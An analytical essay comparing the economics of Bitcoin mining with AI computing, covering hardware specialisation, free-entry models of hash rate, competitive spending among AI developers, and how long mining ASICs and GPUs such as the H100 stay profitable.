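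The last of these periods is the most useful for a comparison with AI. A doubling time of 198 days is 1.28 log points a year. Efficiency contributed 0.33 of this and greater electricity use the other 0.95, or 74 percent. For AI training compute, the estimates of spending's share ranged from 69 to 79 percent, and cheaper computation contributed about 0.34 log points a year. So once mining chips had caught up with the leading edge, mining grew in much the same way as AI training. Hardware improved at about the pace of Moore's law, and higher spending provided most of the rest of the growth.

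### The Accelerator Wall

The switch to ASICs and the later move to finer processes both made mining more efficient, but only better transistors can keep improving a design that is already close to ideal. In 2019 Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, measured how much each had contributed. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much computing a chip's transistors should be capable of, given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They then compared this potential with how fast specialised chips actually did their job:

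gain from specialisation = total gain / gain from better transistors

For Bitcoin ASICs, the number of hashes per second per square millimetre rose about 510-fold between the end of 2012 and 2016. Better transistors contributed a 307-fold gain and specialisation only a 1.7-fold gain. On a log scale, transistors accounted for more than 90 percent of the progress. The gain from specialisation stopped growing in the last two years of the data.

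Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figure of 1.7 covers only the improvement from the first ASICs to later ones, so it is consistent with the roughly 800-fold advantage over GPUs in *ASIC Clouds*. Specialisation brought a very large gain when miners changed the type of chip, and hardly any afterwards. There was little left to invent, since SHA-256 never changed and miners could only keep guessing. ASICBoost, the main later improvement to the algorithm that Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention, provided a one-time gain of 20 percent.

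The same method gave different results for neural networks, the type of model behind modern AI. Fuchs and Wentzlaff looked at FPGAs that ran two image-recognition models:

| Model | Gain in speed | Gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 24× | about 14× |
| VGG-16 | about 9× | about 7× |

Specialisation had contributed a gain of up to sixfold for each model, much more than for Bitcoin ASICs. Researchers were still finding better ways to do the arithmetic and arrange the data. But the gain from specialisation had levelled off among the fastest designs, which were faster mainly because they used more of the chip. The evidence covers only four years and a type of chip that few leading AI developers rely on, so it is weak evidence of how much further GPUs or custom AI chips can improve.

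Fuchs and Wentzlaff also estimated how much more specialised chips would improve by the time transistors stopped shrinking, which they expected to happen at 5 nanometres. For FPGAs running neural networks, they projected that speed would improve only another 2.1- to 3.4-fold. For Bitcoin ASICs, they expected energy efficiency to improve another 1.4- to 5-fold, which works out to a limit of 41 to 12 J/TH.

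The pessimistic end of that range proved wrong in April 2019, when the Antminer S17 reached 36 J/TH. Manufacturing has also moved past 5 nanometres, as Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips show. The optimistic end gives a useful benchmark for mining machines on sale in late 2026, which would need to be rated at about 3 J/TH to have kept up with a two-year doubling in efficiency since the S19 Pro. If the best machine is still near 12 J/TH, efficiency has doubled only about every five years.

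### Can AI repeat the jump from GPUs to ASICs?

If a custom chip could run AI models several hundred times as cheaply as a GPU, forecasts based on GPU trends would be far too low. Magaki and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that such a jump was once possible. They designed 28-nanometre ASIC servers for several workloads and compared them with GPUs. One workload was mining Litecoin, a digital currency whose hash function needs much more memory than Bitcoin's.

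| Workload | Advantage in energy | Advantage in purchase price | Advantage in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 820× | 540× | 1,057× |
| Litecoin | 155× | 59× | 155× |
| Neural networks for images | 112× | 1,175× | 199× |

The total for neural networks is questionable. Magaki and colleagues give the GPU's purchase price as $12,692 for each trillion operations per second, but its total cost, which should include the purchase price, as only $8,499. The 112-fold energy advantage doesn't depend on prices, so it is probably a better guide.

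The GPU in that comparison was Nvidia's K20X, and GPUs have since become much better at AI. The ASIC server could do 235 trillion operations a second, while a single B200 GPU can do 20,000 trillion. If we divide the B200's speed by eight to allow for 4-bit numbers and sparsity, it is still about ten times as fast as the server. Nvidia achieved this partly by adding matrix units, which are circuits specialised for AI. Miners had to switch from GPUs to ASICs to get most of the benefit of specialisation, but AI developers have got much of it from newer GPUs.

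Google's TPUs show the gap closing. According to Xie and colleagues, a server with the first TPU did 14 to 16 times as much inference per watt as one with Nvidia's K80 GPU. But in their comparison of the second TPU with the V100, a newer Nvidia GPU, the TPU only about halved the cost of training an image-recognition model. Some of that saving didn't come from the chip, because the TPU version of the model reached the target accuracy in 64 passes through the training images, while the GPU version needed 84. Adjusting for this 1.3-fold difference leaves the TPU with an advantage of about 1.5-fold per pass. Both costs were rental prices, so they also include any profit Google and Amazon made.

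By Epoch AI's figures, the newer TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Google pays close to production cost for its chips, while Nvidia's customers pay well above it. A two- or threefold advantage is worth a lot of money to a large AI company, but it equals only two to four years of Moore's Law. The 820-fold gain in energy efficiency in mining equaled almost 20 years.

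Memory is a major reason to expect the advantage to stay small. Litecoin's hash function relied on just 128 kilobytes of memory, but that was enough to reduce the ASIC's advantage in total cost from 1,057-fold to 155-fold. AI models need far more memory, and Xie and colleagues describe most deep learning as ultimately limited by it. The first TPU already used a third of its area to store temporary data and a quarter for the matrix unit. A better arithmetic circuit does little for a chip that is waiting for data. Designers of custom AI chips also have to buy high-bandwidth memory from the same few manufacturers as Nvidia, so they can't expect to save much on it.

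AI models also change, whereas Bitcoin ASICs from 2013 and 2020 compute the same function. Magaki and colleagues designed their AI server for convolutional networks, then the standard method for recognising images, but today's language models mostly use transformers. Google changed its own chips in important ways within two years. The first TPU worked with whole numbers and had 8 gigabytes of memory, while the third worked with numbers that have a fractional part and had 32 gigabytes. A designer who expects such changes has to keep the chip flexible, which uses area and energy that a mining chip can devote to hashing.

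The best argument for a larger jump is that AI companies now run enormous numbers of similar inference calculations. Training methods may change every few months, but a company that serves a popular model to millions of users repeats the same operations with the same stored numbers each time. Different users' requests are also mostly independent, like guesses in mining. If models changed less, a designer could fix the number format, the amount of memory and the connections between chips to suit one type of model, and remove everything that type doesn't need.

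The scale of inference also makes it easy to justify the cost of designing a chip. Magaki and colleagues propose a "two-for-two rule", under which a custom chip is likely to save money if the computation's yearly cost is at least twice the chip's development cost and the chip at least halves the cost of each operation. A company that just meets both conditions recovers its investment in one year. More generally, if the yearly computing bill is r times the development cost, the chip pays for itself within a year if it cuts the cost of each operation by a factor of at least r/(r − 1).

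If a company spends $40 billion a year on computing, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, a chip that cost $1 billion to develop would pay for itself in a year by cutting that bill 2.5 percent. This is a good reason to expect more custom AI chips, but it also makes their popularity weak evidence of a Bitcoin-style jump. UC San Diego's page on Taylor's work lists Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Alibaba among the companies developing their own chips, and all of them could be investing sensibly even if their chips were only slightly better than Nvidia's.

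It therefore seems plausible that custom chips will bring a further two- or threefold gain, and more if AI companies settle on one model design for several years. A gain of several hundredfold seems very unlikely, because models still depend so heavily on memory and GPUs already include the specialised circuits that would have provided much of that gain.

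## Testing whether AI computing follows the economics of mining

When Bitcoin miners get better machines, competition pushes them to do more hashing, but the network still produces the same number of blocks. AI developers face some of the same pressure, because a company that wants the best model may have to spend heavily just to keep its place. But extra computing gives AI users more or better answers. The mining analogy therefore describes developers' profits better than it describes what their spending produces.

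Higher spending accounted for about three quarters of the recent growth in both mining and AI training. This is weak evidence that the two industries have the same economics, because any industry whose budget grows much faster than its hardware improves will show a similar split. Asking why spending grows and what would stop that growth is a more useful test.

### The free-entry condition

Free entry means that newcomers keep joining until the expected profit of one more entrant is zero. Suppose miners together earn R dollars a day, each hash takes e kilowatt-hours, and electricity costs p dollars per kilowatt-hour. If the network computes H hashes a day, its electricity bill is H × e × p. As long as the bill is smaller than R, someone can profit by adding a machine. Each new machine raises H but leaves R unchanged, because the difficulty adjustment keeps the number of blocks steady. If electricity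 were the only cost, entry would stop at:

H = R / (e × p)

Miners also pay for machines, buildings and staff. If these cost k dollars per hash, the condition becomes:

H = R / (e × p + k)

The first formula is therefore an upper limit, and the second is the level that free entry pushes the network towards.

*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) states the same condition for a single block: the cost of running the whole network until someone finds it equals the reward for finding it. Economists call this a rent-seeking tournament, in which the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth. *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* (Ma, Gans and Tourky) reaches a similar result with a model of companies racing to make a discovery. For a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources mining uses, and the difficulty of the puzzle affects only how long transactions take.

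The last miner to enter makes zero profit, but a miner with unusually cheap electricity can still make money, since the reward has to cover the costs of competitors who pay more for theirs.

### A worked example

We can test the formula with figures for November 2025. The reward was 3.125 bitcoins per block, so 144 blocks a day paid 450 bitcoins. Transaction fees added about 0.6 percent, according to *Hashrate Index Roundup (November 3, 2025)* (Farahani, 2025). Miners usually quote revenue per petahash per second (PH/s), or one thousand trillion guesses a second. Daily revenue per PH/s averaged $39.82, or 0.00041 bitcoins, that month, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025). This implies a price of about $97,000 per bitcoin and total revenue of about $44 million a day.

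Suppose a typical machine uses 20 joules per trillion hashes and electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running one PH/s for a day then takes 480 kilowatt-hours and costs $24. Dividing $44 million by $24 gives an upper limit of about 1.83 million PH/s, or 1,830 exahashes per second (EH/s).

The actual hash rate averaged 1,088 EH/s in the 30 days to 1 December, according to Hashrate Index (2025). That is 59 percent of the limit, so under these assumptions miners spent about 59 percent of their revenue on electricity. They had about $16 a day per PH/s left for other costs and profit.

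Full costs give a closer estimate. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Q3 Look-Back and 2026 Outlook* (2025) puts the median total cost for publicly traded miners at about $44.80 per PH/s per day. If every miner had that cost, free entry would support a network of about 980 EH/s. The actual network was 11 percent larger. We would expect the network to be somewhat above its zero-profit size soon after a fall in the price of bitcoin, because miners have already paid for their machines and keep running them as long as revenue covers the electricity.

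### What better machines change

The table starts from the November 2025 network and changes one condition at a time. It assumes that miners have had time to adjust.

| Change | Hash rate | Electricity use | Blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 EH/s | 22 GW | 144 |
| Energy and all other costs per hash halve | 2,180 EH/s | 22 GW | 144 |
| Only energy per hash halves | 1,550 EH/s | 15 GW | 144 |
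| Bitcoin price doubles | 2,180 EH/s | 44 GW | 144 |
| Block reward halves | 545 EH/s | 11 GW | 144 |

Halving e, the energy per hash, doubles the number of hashes only if the other costs per hash fall as well. This is a reasonable assumption over long periods, since the hardware price per hash and the energy per hash fell by almost the same factor between the GPU era and 2016. Total electricity use then stays the same, because miners compute twice as many hashes with half the energy each.

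The first miner to buy a more efficient machine gains an advantage because rivals still have higher costs. As rivals upgrade too, the mining difficulty rises and the advantage disappears. Every miner has a reason to upgrade, even though miners as a group end up with the same revenue and the same number of blocks.

Extra hashes might still seem worthwhile if they made Bitcoin safer. An attacker with more computing power than all honest miners combined can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice. But better machines are available to attackers too. In Budish's model, an attack is unprofitable only if:

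reward per block > value of the attack / (A × t)

Here A is the attacker's computing power as a multiple of the honest network's, and t is the length of the attack in blocks. The condition does not include the number of hashes. At the November 2025 reward of about $305,000 per block, an attacker with 1.2 times the honest network's power would spend about $3.7 million on a ten-block attack, regardless of how efficient its machines were. If attacking became 1,000 times as valuable, the reward would have to rise 1,000-fold to keep the network safe.

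The attacker would also collect block rewards, so the net cost could be much lower. But a successful attack could destroy confidence in Bitcoin and make the attacker's ASICs worthless. Budish estimates that losing the hardware would raise the cost by three to four orders of magnitude, which may explain why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin this way.

### How well free entry fits the data

In *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, Prat and Walter (2018) tried to predict the hash rate from miners' revenue. In their model, miners buy machines only when revenue per hash reaches a threshold. New machines then raise the difficulty and push revenue per hash back down. The threshold falls steadily as machines improve. If revenue drops, miners stop buying but leave their existing machines on, so the predicted hash rate never falls.

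Prat and Walter fitted only two numbers, the starting threshold and its rate of decline, separately for the GPU period (April 2011 to January 2013) and the ASIC period (October 2014 to March 2017). The simulation started from the first day's hash rate and was never corrected, but it followed the actual hash rate closely in both periods. When fitted to only part of the ASIC period, the model also predicted the rest well. The same test was inconclusive for the GPU period because miners reached the threshold too rarely to determine its rate of decline.

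This is good evidence for free entry, with two reservations. Prat and Walter left out the switch to ASICs, when technology improved much faster than the steady pace their model assumes. Their fitted rate for the second period also implies that the cost of hashing halved every 11 months, while the energy efficiency of the best machines doubled only about every two and a half years. Falling machine prices could explain part of the gap, but the fitted rate may also reflect other influences that the model leaves out.

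Dai, Kou and colleagues (2021), in *Bitcoin mining and electricity consumption*, let miners switch machines off, which they needed to explain large drops in the hash rate in late 2018 and 2021. In their model, the ratio of electricity use to miners' revenue moves within a range, much as the simple formula implies, and electricity use does not grow indefinitely. For simplicity, they assumed that miners retire the same fraction of old and new machines, although in practice miners would usually retire the least efficient ones first.

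Entry can be slow even when mining is very profitable. Lasi and Saul (2020), in *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin*, estimated how quickly miners closed the gap between revenue and electricity costs. The best fit was a delay of 1,482 days until about mid-2019 and 264 days afterwards. They attribute the long delay to a shortage of mining hardware. They acknowledge that changing the delay partway through is a crude way to improve the fit, but the result is plausible, because the supply of machines affects how fast the hash rate reaches the level that free entry implies.

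Song and Aste compared the cost of mining with the value of Bitcoin transactions. Their minimum estimate of the daily energy bill grew about a millionfold between 2010 and 2020, and transaction volume grew by a similar factor, from about $1,000 to nearly $1 billion a day. The ratio of energy cost to transaction volume had no trend. It averaged 0.14 percent over the decade and 0.3 percent from 2018, and on 80 percent of days it was between 0.02 and 0.4 percent.

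Song and Aste see this as support for the idea that mining must cost a sizable fraction of the value it protects. Free entry is a simpler explanation. Miners' rewards and users' transactions are both in bitcoins, so their dollar values tend to rise and fall together without anyone having to choose a level of mining that deters attacks. The stable ratio is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show that Bitcoin spends the right amount on security.

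### What price falls and halvings did

When the price of bitcoin falls, revenue falls immediately, but the hash rate may take longer to respond. In November 2025, the average price was 15.5 percent lower than in October, while difficulty was 2.7 percent higher. Revenue per hash fell by almost 18 percent, as expected from these two changes (0.845 / 1.027 ≈ 0.823).

There was only weak evidence that miners were switching off machines. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Falls to Record Low* (2025) reports that the weekly average hash rate fell from 1,124 EH/s in mid-November to about 1,060, but this decline could easily have been chance. Analysts estimate the hash rate from the number of blocks found, which in a normal week is about 1,008 with a standard deviation of 32, or 3 percent, so a 6 percent difference between two weeks is not unusual. By 1 December, Hashrate Index's weekly average was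 back up to 1,101 EH/s.

Most miners could still cover their electricity costs, which were $50 per megawatt-hour for those paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Machines that used less than 19 joules per trillion hashes earned $90 per megawatt-hour, and those that used 19 to 25 joules earned $69. Only the least efficient group, at 25 to 38 joules, earned less than $50. These machines earned $48, so a miner with slightly cheaper power could keep them on. According to *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis* (Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun, 2016), larger miners also commonly mine at a loss when prices are low and keep the coins until prices recover.

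Low prices affect new purchases sooner. TheEnergyMag reports that the payback time for new hardware had passed 1,200 days in November 2025. This was longer than the wait until the next halving of the block reward, so a buyer would have to recover part of the investment after the number of new coins per block had halved. In February 2026, the asset manager VanEck (2026) reported a declining hash rate and tighter conditions for miners.

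Price rises increase the hash rate. In August and September 2015, bitcoin traded at around $250 and the hash rate was falling. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun found that the hash rate grew by about 66 percent the following December and January, when the price was around $400.

Bitcoin's block reward halved in November 2012, July 2016, May 2020 and April 2024. If nothing else changed, each halving should eventually cut the hash rate in half. Lasi and Saul warned in April 2020 that the network might be close to "peak hash" if the price stayed near $7,300. But the price rose to about $9,600 by the time of the May halving, and to about ten times that by November 2025. The 2020 and 2024 halvings cut the reward from 12.5 to 3.125 bitcoins, so daily revenue from new coins in November 2025 was about 2.5 times as high as just before the May 2020 halving. The hash rate grew more, to about nine times its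 earlier level, because hashing had become cheaper.

The months after the 2024 halving followed a similar pattern. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Dips as Difficulty Tops 100 Trillion for First Time* (2024) reports that the hash rate averaged 728 EH/s about six months later and that difficulty had reached a new record. Over the next year, the hash rate rose by 49 percent while revenue per PH/s fell only from about $43 to $40 a day, so most of the growth was matched by higher total revenue. Miners also know the halving dates years in advance and can plan purchases around them. Prat and Walter's model leaves out this foresight, which probably explains why it fits less well around July 2016.

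### More computing gives AI users more

Bitcoin miners divide a reward whose size does not depend on their total computing power, and extra computing cannot make a guess at Bitcoin's puzzle more useful to the miner who pays for it. In AI, doubling the computing used for inference can produce about twice as many answers, or longer and better ones. Developers can also use extra computing to train a better model.

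Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If elasticity is ε and the price halves, buyers use 2<sup>ε</sup> times as much and spend 2<sup>ε−1</sup> times as much.

| Elasticity | Quantity after the price halves | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 0.71× |
| 1 | 2× | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 1.41× |
| 2 | 4× | 2× |

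Prat and Walter point out that mining has an elasticity of exactly 1, because Bitcoin's rules fix total revenue regardless of how many hashes the network computes. No such rule fixes the elasticity for AI. If the price of answers halves, a company might have the same documents summarised and spend half as much, or it might have every document checked five times and spend more than before.

Spending on AI chips has grown much faster than it would in an industry with fixed revenue. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and performance per dollar about 1.49-fold, which implies that spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. A price elasticity of demand of 2.3 would explain this growth, but only if falling prices caused all of it. Better models also attracted new users, and many buyers were investing for demand they expected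 later.

Demand for mining depends on the bitcoin price, so when that price drops, every miner's revenue falls the same day. AI developers serve many kinds of customers, and a programmer who saves several hours may be willing to pay far more for an answer than someone who wants a recipe. As answers get cheaper, developers can reach uses that were not worth the old price, but it is hard to know in advance how many such uses exist. AI revenue is therefore harder to predict from hardware costs than mining revenue is from the bitcoin price.

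### Entry and identical products

Anyone can enter mining by buying a machine and downloading the software, and a new miner's hashes are worth as much as an old one's. It is much harder to start developing leading AI models, because a newcomer needs scarce chips, skilled researchers and enough money for an increasingly expensive training run. Existing developers may therefore earn profits for some time without attracting enough competition to eliminate those profits.

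Some parts of the AI industry are closer to mining. An hour on a particular chip is much the same product whichever data centre provides it, and several companies can offer the same freely available model. Competition should push prices in these businesses towards cost, though shortages of chips or electricity can delay it. Thin margins in chip rental don't necessarily mean that the companies with the best models have thin margins too.

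AI computing and Bitcoin mining also compete for some of the same resources, such as sites with large electricity supplies. TheEnergyMag reports that public miners, which already had such sites, were borrowing heavily in late 2025 to fund a move into AI and other high-performance computing. This suggests that they expected AI to pay better than mining, but it is weak evidence that AI was highly profitable, because mining was in its least profitable period on record.

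This competition could directly lower Bitcoin's hash rate. If an AI company offers more for a site's electricity, the miner's real cost of power is the income it gives up by continuing to mine. In the simple formula, raising p from 5 to 6 cents would lower the upper limit on the hash rate by one sixth.

### Spending to keep one's place

The best argument for the mining analogy is that customers may care about which model is best, even when several are very good. If most of the profit goes to the leader, a developer's computing has value partly because rivals have less of it. When one company adds computing, the others then have to respond, and all of them may end up with higher bills and the same ranking as before.

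A miner that bought no machines between November 2024 and November 2025 would have kept the same hash rate but lost a third of its share of the rewards. An AI developer whose largest training run stayed the same size would fall behind faster. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so after a year the developer would be using only about a fifth as much as a competitor that kept up.

We can estimate how much such a contest would cost with a simple model. Suppose several equally capable developers compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Miners compete for a block in the same way. A developer who spends x while its rivals together spend Y expects a profit of:

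V × x / (x + Y) − x

It is worth spending another dollar until V × Y / (x + Y)² falls to 1. If n developers all spend the same amount, their total spending is:

V × (n − 1) / n

Two developers would spend half the prize between them, three would spend two thirds, and ten would spend 90 percent. With thousands of miners, almost nothing is left as profit. A contest between a few AI developers can therefore be very expensive and still leave some profit.

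Total spending depends on how strongly each developer's spending affects its chance of winning. If that chance is proportional to spending raised to the power of 1.5, total spending is 1.5 times as high as in the original model, and three developers together spend the entire value of the prize. Total spending is lower when developers are unevenly matched. In the original model with two developers, it falls from 50 to 37.5 percent of the prize if one gets three times as much from each dollar as the other.

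Better chips would not reduce spending in this model. If every developer gets twice as much computing per dollar, nobody's chance of winning changes, so nobody has a reason to spend less. The same is true of mining, but in AI users benefit because all the models have had more training. A developer could lose money while its customers got a much better product.

The model also leaves out the effect of AI progress on the size of the prize, V. If better AI brings in new customers, V grows with total spending, and the industry can afford to spend more. Past work doesn't improve a miner's chance of winning the next block, but an AI developer carries its research, customers and data into the next round. This can help a leader stay ahead for longer. A longer lead is more valuable, and it could persuade followers either to spend more or to give up.

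### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

Developers' accounts could help us tell a contest for rank from investment to meet growing demand.

| Evidence | Mostly a contest for rank | Mostly growing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar of compute | Falls as all developers spend more | Holds steady or rises |
| Developers' profit margins | Shrink even as sales grow | Stay healthy once new capacity is in use |
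| Timing of new spending | Follows rivals' spending or model releases | Follows a developer's own sales and waiting customers |

Revenue per dollar of compute is a better measure than revenue per operation. If price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, revenue per operation can fall by about a third each year without any fall in revenue per dollar. Analysts should also separate training costs from inference costs where they can, because inference costs rise with sales, while a contest to have the best model would mainly raise spending on training and research.

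By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about 92 times its 2023 level. Revenue would have to grow by the same factor for each dollar of compute to bring in as much as before. Slower revenue growth would fit the contest explanation, but it could also mean that Anthropic was building capacity ahead of demand. Faster growth would make it hard to argue that the extra spending was mostly waste.

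Compute spending is growing at fairly similar rates at Anthropic and OpenAI. We would expect this whether they were matching each other's spending or responding separately to the same rise in demand. A more informative test would need more than annual growth rates, because it would check whether one company raises its training budget after the other releases a better model, while its own sales stay the same.

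Profit margins further up the supply chain are easier to observe. In the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia kept about $87 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue after production costs. Its margin would probably be much lower if competitors could freely enter the market and make equally good chips. At that quarter's pace, Nvidia's sales would be about $463 billion a year. Its customers have to recover that amount, plus the cost of electricity and buildings, over the working lives of the products they buy.

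Equipment makers also received much of the money in mining. Prat and Walter (2021) found that miners invested a significant share of their rewards in equipment and kept only a limited income from creating new coins. Low profits at AI developers would therefore not prove that users got little value from their computing, because Nvidia and the memory makers might be collecting much of what users pay.

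Spending on AI chips has grown far too fast for AI companies to be dividing a fixed prize, as one version of the mining analogy assumes. The available figures don't show how much of the leading developers' spending is an attempt to stay ahead of each other. A forecaster who uses the mining model for AI should therefore let total revenue grow and treat the share of it spent on competing as uncertain.

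## Estimating how quickly AI chips lose value

AI chips should stay profitable for longer than mining machines, because they rent for many times what they cost to run. An H100 bought at the start of 2024 could probably be run at a profit for four and a half to eight years. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, which is within that range. How long a chip stays profitable depends mostly on how fast rents fall once chips stop being scarce.

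### When to retire a machine

It makes sense to keep a machine running as long as:

revenue per hour > power use × electricity price + other running costs

Running costs are the costs that stop when the owner switches the machine off. They exclude the purchase price, which the owner has already paid. A machine that will never earn back its price can therefore still be worth running, as long as its income exceeds its running costs. Once its income falls below them, the machine is worth nothing, even if it still works perfectly.

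Progress shortens a machine's life by making its output cheaper. The old machine does the same work with the same electricity, but newer ones do that work for less, and competition pulls the price down. If revenue starts at m times the running cost and halves every T months, the machine lasts for:

economic life = T × log<sub>2</sub>(m)

A machine that earns twice its running cost can cover that cost for two years if revenue halves every two years, or for one year if revenue halves every year. A machine that earns eight times its running cost lasts three times as long, because revenue has to halve three times before it falls to the running cost.

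In mining, free entry lowers revenue per hash as machines improve. The table applies the rule to one PH/s of mining capacity in November 2025, with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That capacity earned $39.82 a day at the time.

| Machine | J/TH | Electricity per day | Left over per day | Highest electricity price it could bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 (2016) | 98 | $117.60 | −$77.78 | 1.7 cents |
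| Antminer S19 Pro (2020) | 30 | $36.00 | $3.82 | 5.5 cents |
| A newer machine | 20 | $24.00 | $15.82 | 8.3 cents |

The electricity to run an S9 in good condition would cost almost three times what the machine earned. The newer machine earned 1.66 times its electricity cost. If the bitcoin price held steady and revenue per hash halved every two years, its revenue would fall below its electricity cost in about a year and a half.

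### How long mining machines last

De Vries and Stoll (2021), in *Bitcoin's growing e-waste problem*, used this rule to estimate the lifetimes of mining ASICs. For each day they calculated the energy use at which a machine would just break even:

break-even J/TH = daily revenue per TH/s / (0.024 × electricity price × 1.10 × 1.05)

The 0.024 converts watts into kilowatt-hours per day. The factor of 1.10 covers cooling, and 1.05 allows for machines that use more power than advertised. A machine's life ran from its release to the first day it failed the test. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average life was 1.29 years.

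They also estimated that miners were running about 2.9 million devices in May 2021, with a total weight of 39,750 metric tons. Dividing that weight by the devices' average life gives roughly 31,000 tons of electronic waste a year, similar to the Netherlands' waste from small computing and telecoms equipment.

The average life looks too short for several reasons. It leaves out machines that were still profitable in May 2021. The method also counts a machine's life as over after one unprofitable day, although its owner could store it until the price of bitcoin recovered or sell it to someone with cheaper power. De Vries and Stoll date the end of the S9's profitable life to October 2019, but MiningBoard's hardware history describes it as the industry's main machine until 2020 or 2021. Compass Mining, a mining company, put the life of a well-maintained machine at three to five years, according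 to Digital Money Box's *Bitcoin's High E-Waste Rate Worsens Environmental Concerns*. A life that long would cut the waste estimate to between 8,000 and 13,000 tons a year.

The test also errs in the other direction, overstating how long a machine is profitable for its owner, because most buyers get it some time after its release. The S9 passed the test for 3.39 years, but sales peaked in 2018, so the average S9 had only 1.33 profitable years. Late buyers also miss the most productive period, since a typical machine had mined 35 percent of its lifetime bitcoins within three months of release and about 80 percent within a year.

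Machines have probably lasted longer since then. In autumn 2024, when one PH/s earned about $43 a day, a machine could cover its electricity if it used no more than 31 J/TH. The S19 Pro uses 30 J/TH, so it was still covering its electricity more than four years after its release, though it may have failed to do so for short periods before then. By November 2025 the break-even level had fallen to 28.7 J/TH, too low for the S19 Pro. We would expect machines to last longer once efficiency was doubling only every two years or so.

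A used mining machine is worth roughly the profit it can still earn, so its resale price should change by a larger percentage than mining revenue does. When revenue per hash fell almost 18 percent between October and November 2025, the daily surplus of a 20 J/TH machine fell 35 percent and that of an S19 Pro fell 69 percent. Buyers who expected the fall to last should have lowered their offers most for old machines. The supply of used machines also affects resale prices. After China cracked down on mining in 2021, the manufacturer Bitmain temporarily stopped selling new machines to help owners sell their old ones.

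### An old AI chip beside a new one

We can apply the same rule to an H100 and a B300, a recent Nvidia chip, using the list prices that the cloud company Nebius introduced in October 2026. These were $4.50 an hour for the H100 and $9.50 for the B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

To estimate running costs, we double the H100's rated power of 0.7 kilowatts to allow for cooling and the rest of the server. For the B300, we use figures for the closely related GB300. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the price of a rack of 72 GPUs at about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU. We assume that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and that yearly maintenance costs 3 percent of the purchase price, the rate in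 *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025).

| Per hour | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| List rent | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Electricity | $0.14 | $0.21 |
| Maintenance | $0.11 | $0.14 |
| Rent divided by running cost | 18 | 27 |

The newer chip is better on every measure that matters to its owner, but the H100 still earns 18 times its running cost. Most customers pay less than list price, so a contract rent is a safer starting point. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The next table shows how long an H100 from the start of 2024 would cover its running costs if rents then fell steadily. Rents that halve every 21 months would match the long-run improvement in price-performance, and rents that halve every 12 months would match its recent pace.

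| Starting rent | Halves every 12 months | Halves every 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 in October 2025 | 4.5 years | 6.6 years |
| $2.35 in March 2026 | 5.4 years | 7.8 years |

The estimate leaves out the costs of staff and space. Including them would shorten these lives, particularly where power is scarce. A megawatt supports about 714 H100s or 476 B300s. At list rents, the B300s would bring in about $11.5 million more a year and cost about $20 million to buy, so the extra rent would cover their purchase price in less than two years. The owner of a full data centre might therefore replace H100s that were still very profitable. But those H100s could still be used elsewhere, and selling them at second-hand prices would cover much of the cost of the new chips.

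### What older chips can still do

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) tested how far this reuse can go by building a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2018, and serving language models on it for a year. The table shows the paper's figures for cost per million tokens (word fragments) at US electricity prices, for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

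| | V100, small model | H100, small model | V100, large model | H100, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.0014 | $0.0006 | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Electricity and chips over three years | $0.0017 | $0.01 | $0.26 | $0.09 |
| Price charged by one provider | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.88 | $0.88 |

At the prices in the last row, the V100s could cover their electricity on either model. If competition pushed the large model's price down to 9 cents, the full cost of using H100s, the V100s would have to stop serving it. They could still serve the small model, because used V100s are so cheap that their total cost is below the H100's.

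The estimate of the V100s' electricity cost may be too low. If the H100s ran at their rated power, the emissions that Cao and colleagues report imply that each V100 drew only about 100 watts, though it is rated at 300. At 300 watts, the large model would cost 60 cents in electricity, leaving little room for other costs. On the small model, the V100s would still be somewhat cheaper after adding the cost of the used servers that house them.

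Wear does not seem to be the main limit. Only one GPU failed during the year, along with five CPUs and two network cards. GPUs in France's Jean Zay supercomputer run intensively for five or six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). However, *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, assumes a life of three to seven years, partly because observed failure rates suggest that some GPUs won't last as long as companies assume in their accounts.

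### What rents and resale prices show

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Rents had once peaked near $8 an hour, according to Thunder Compute (2026), a company that rents out GPUs. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. After two or three years, a typical mining ASIC of the 2010s would have earned nearly all the bitcoins it ever would.

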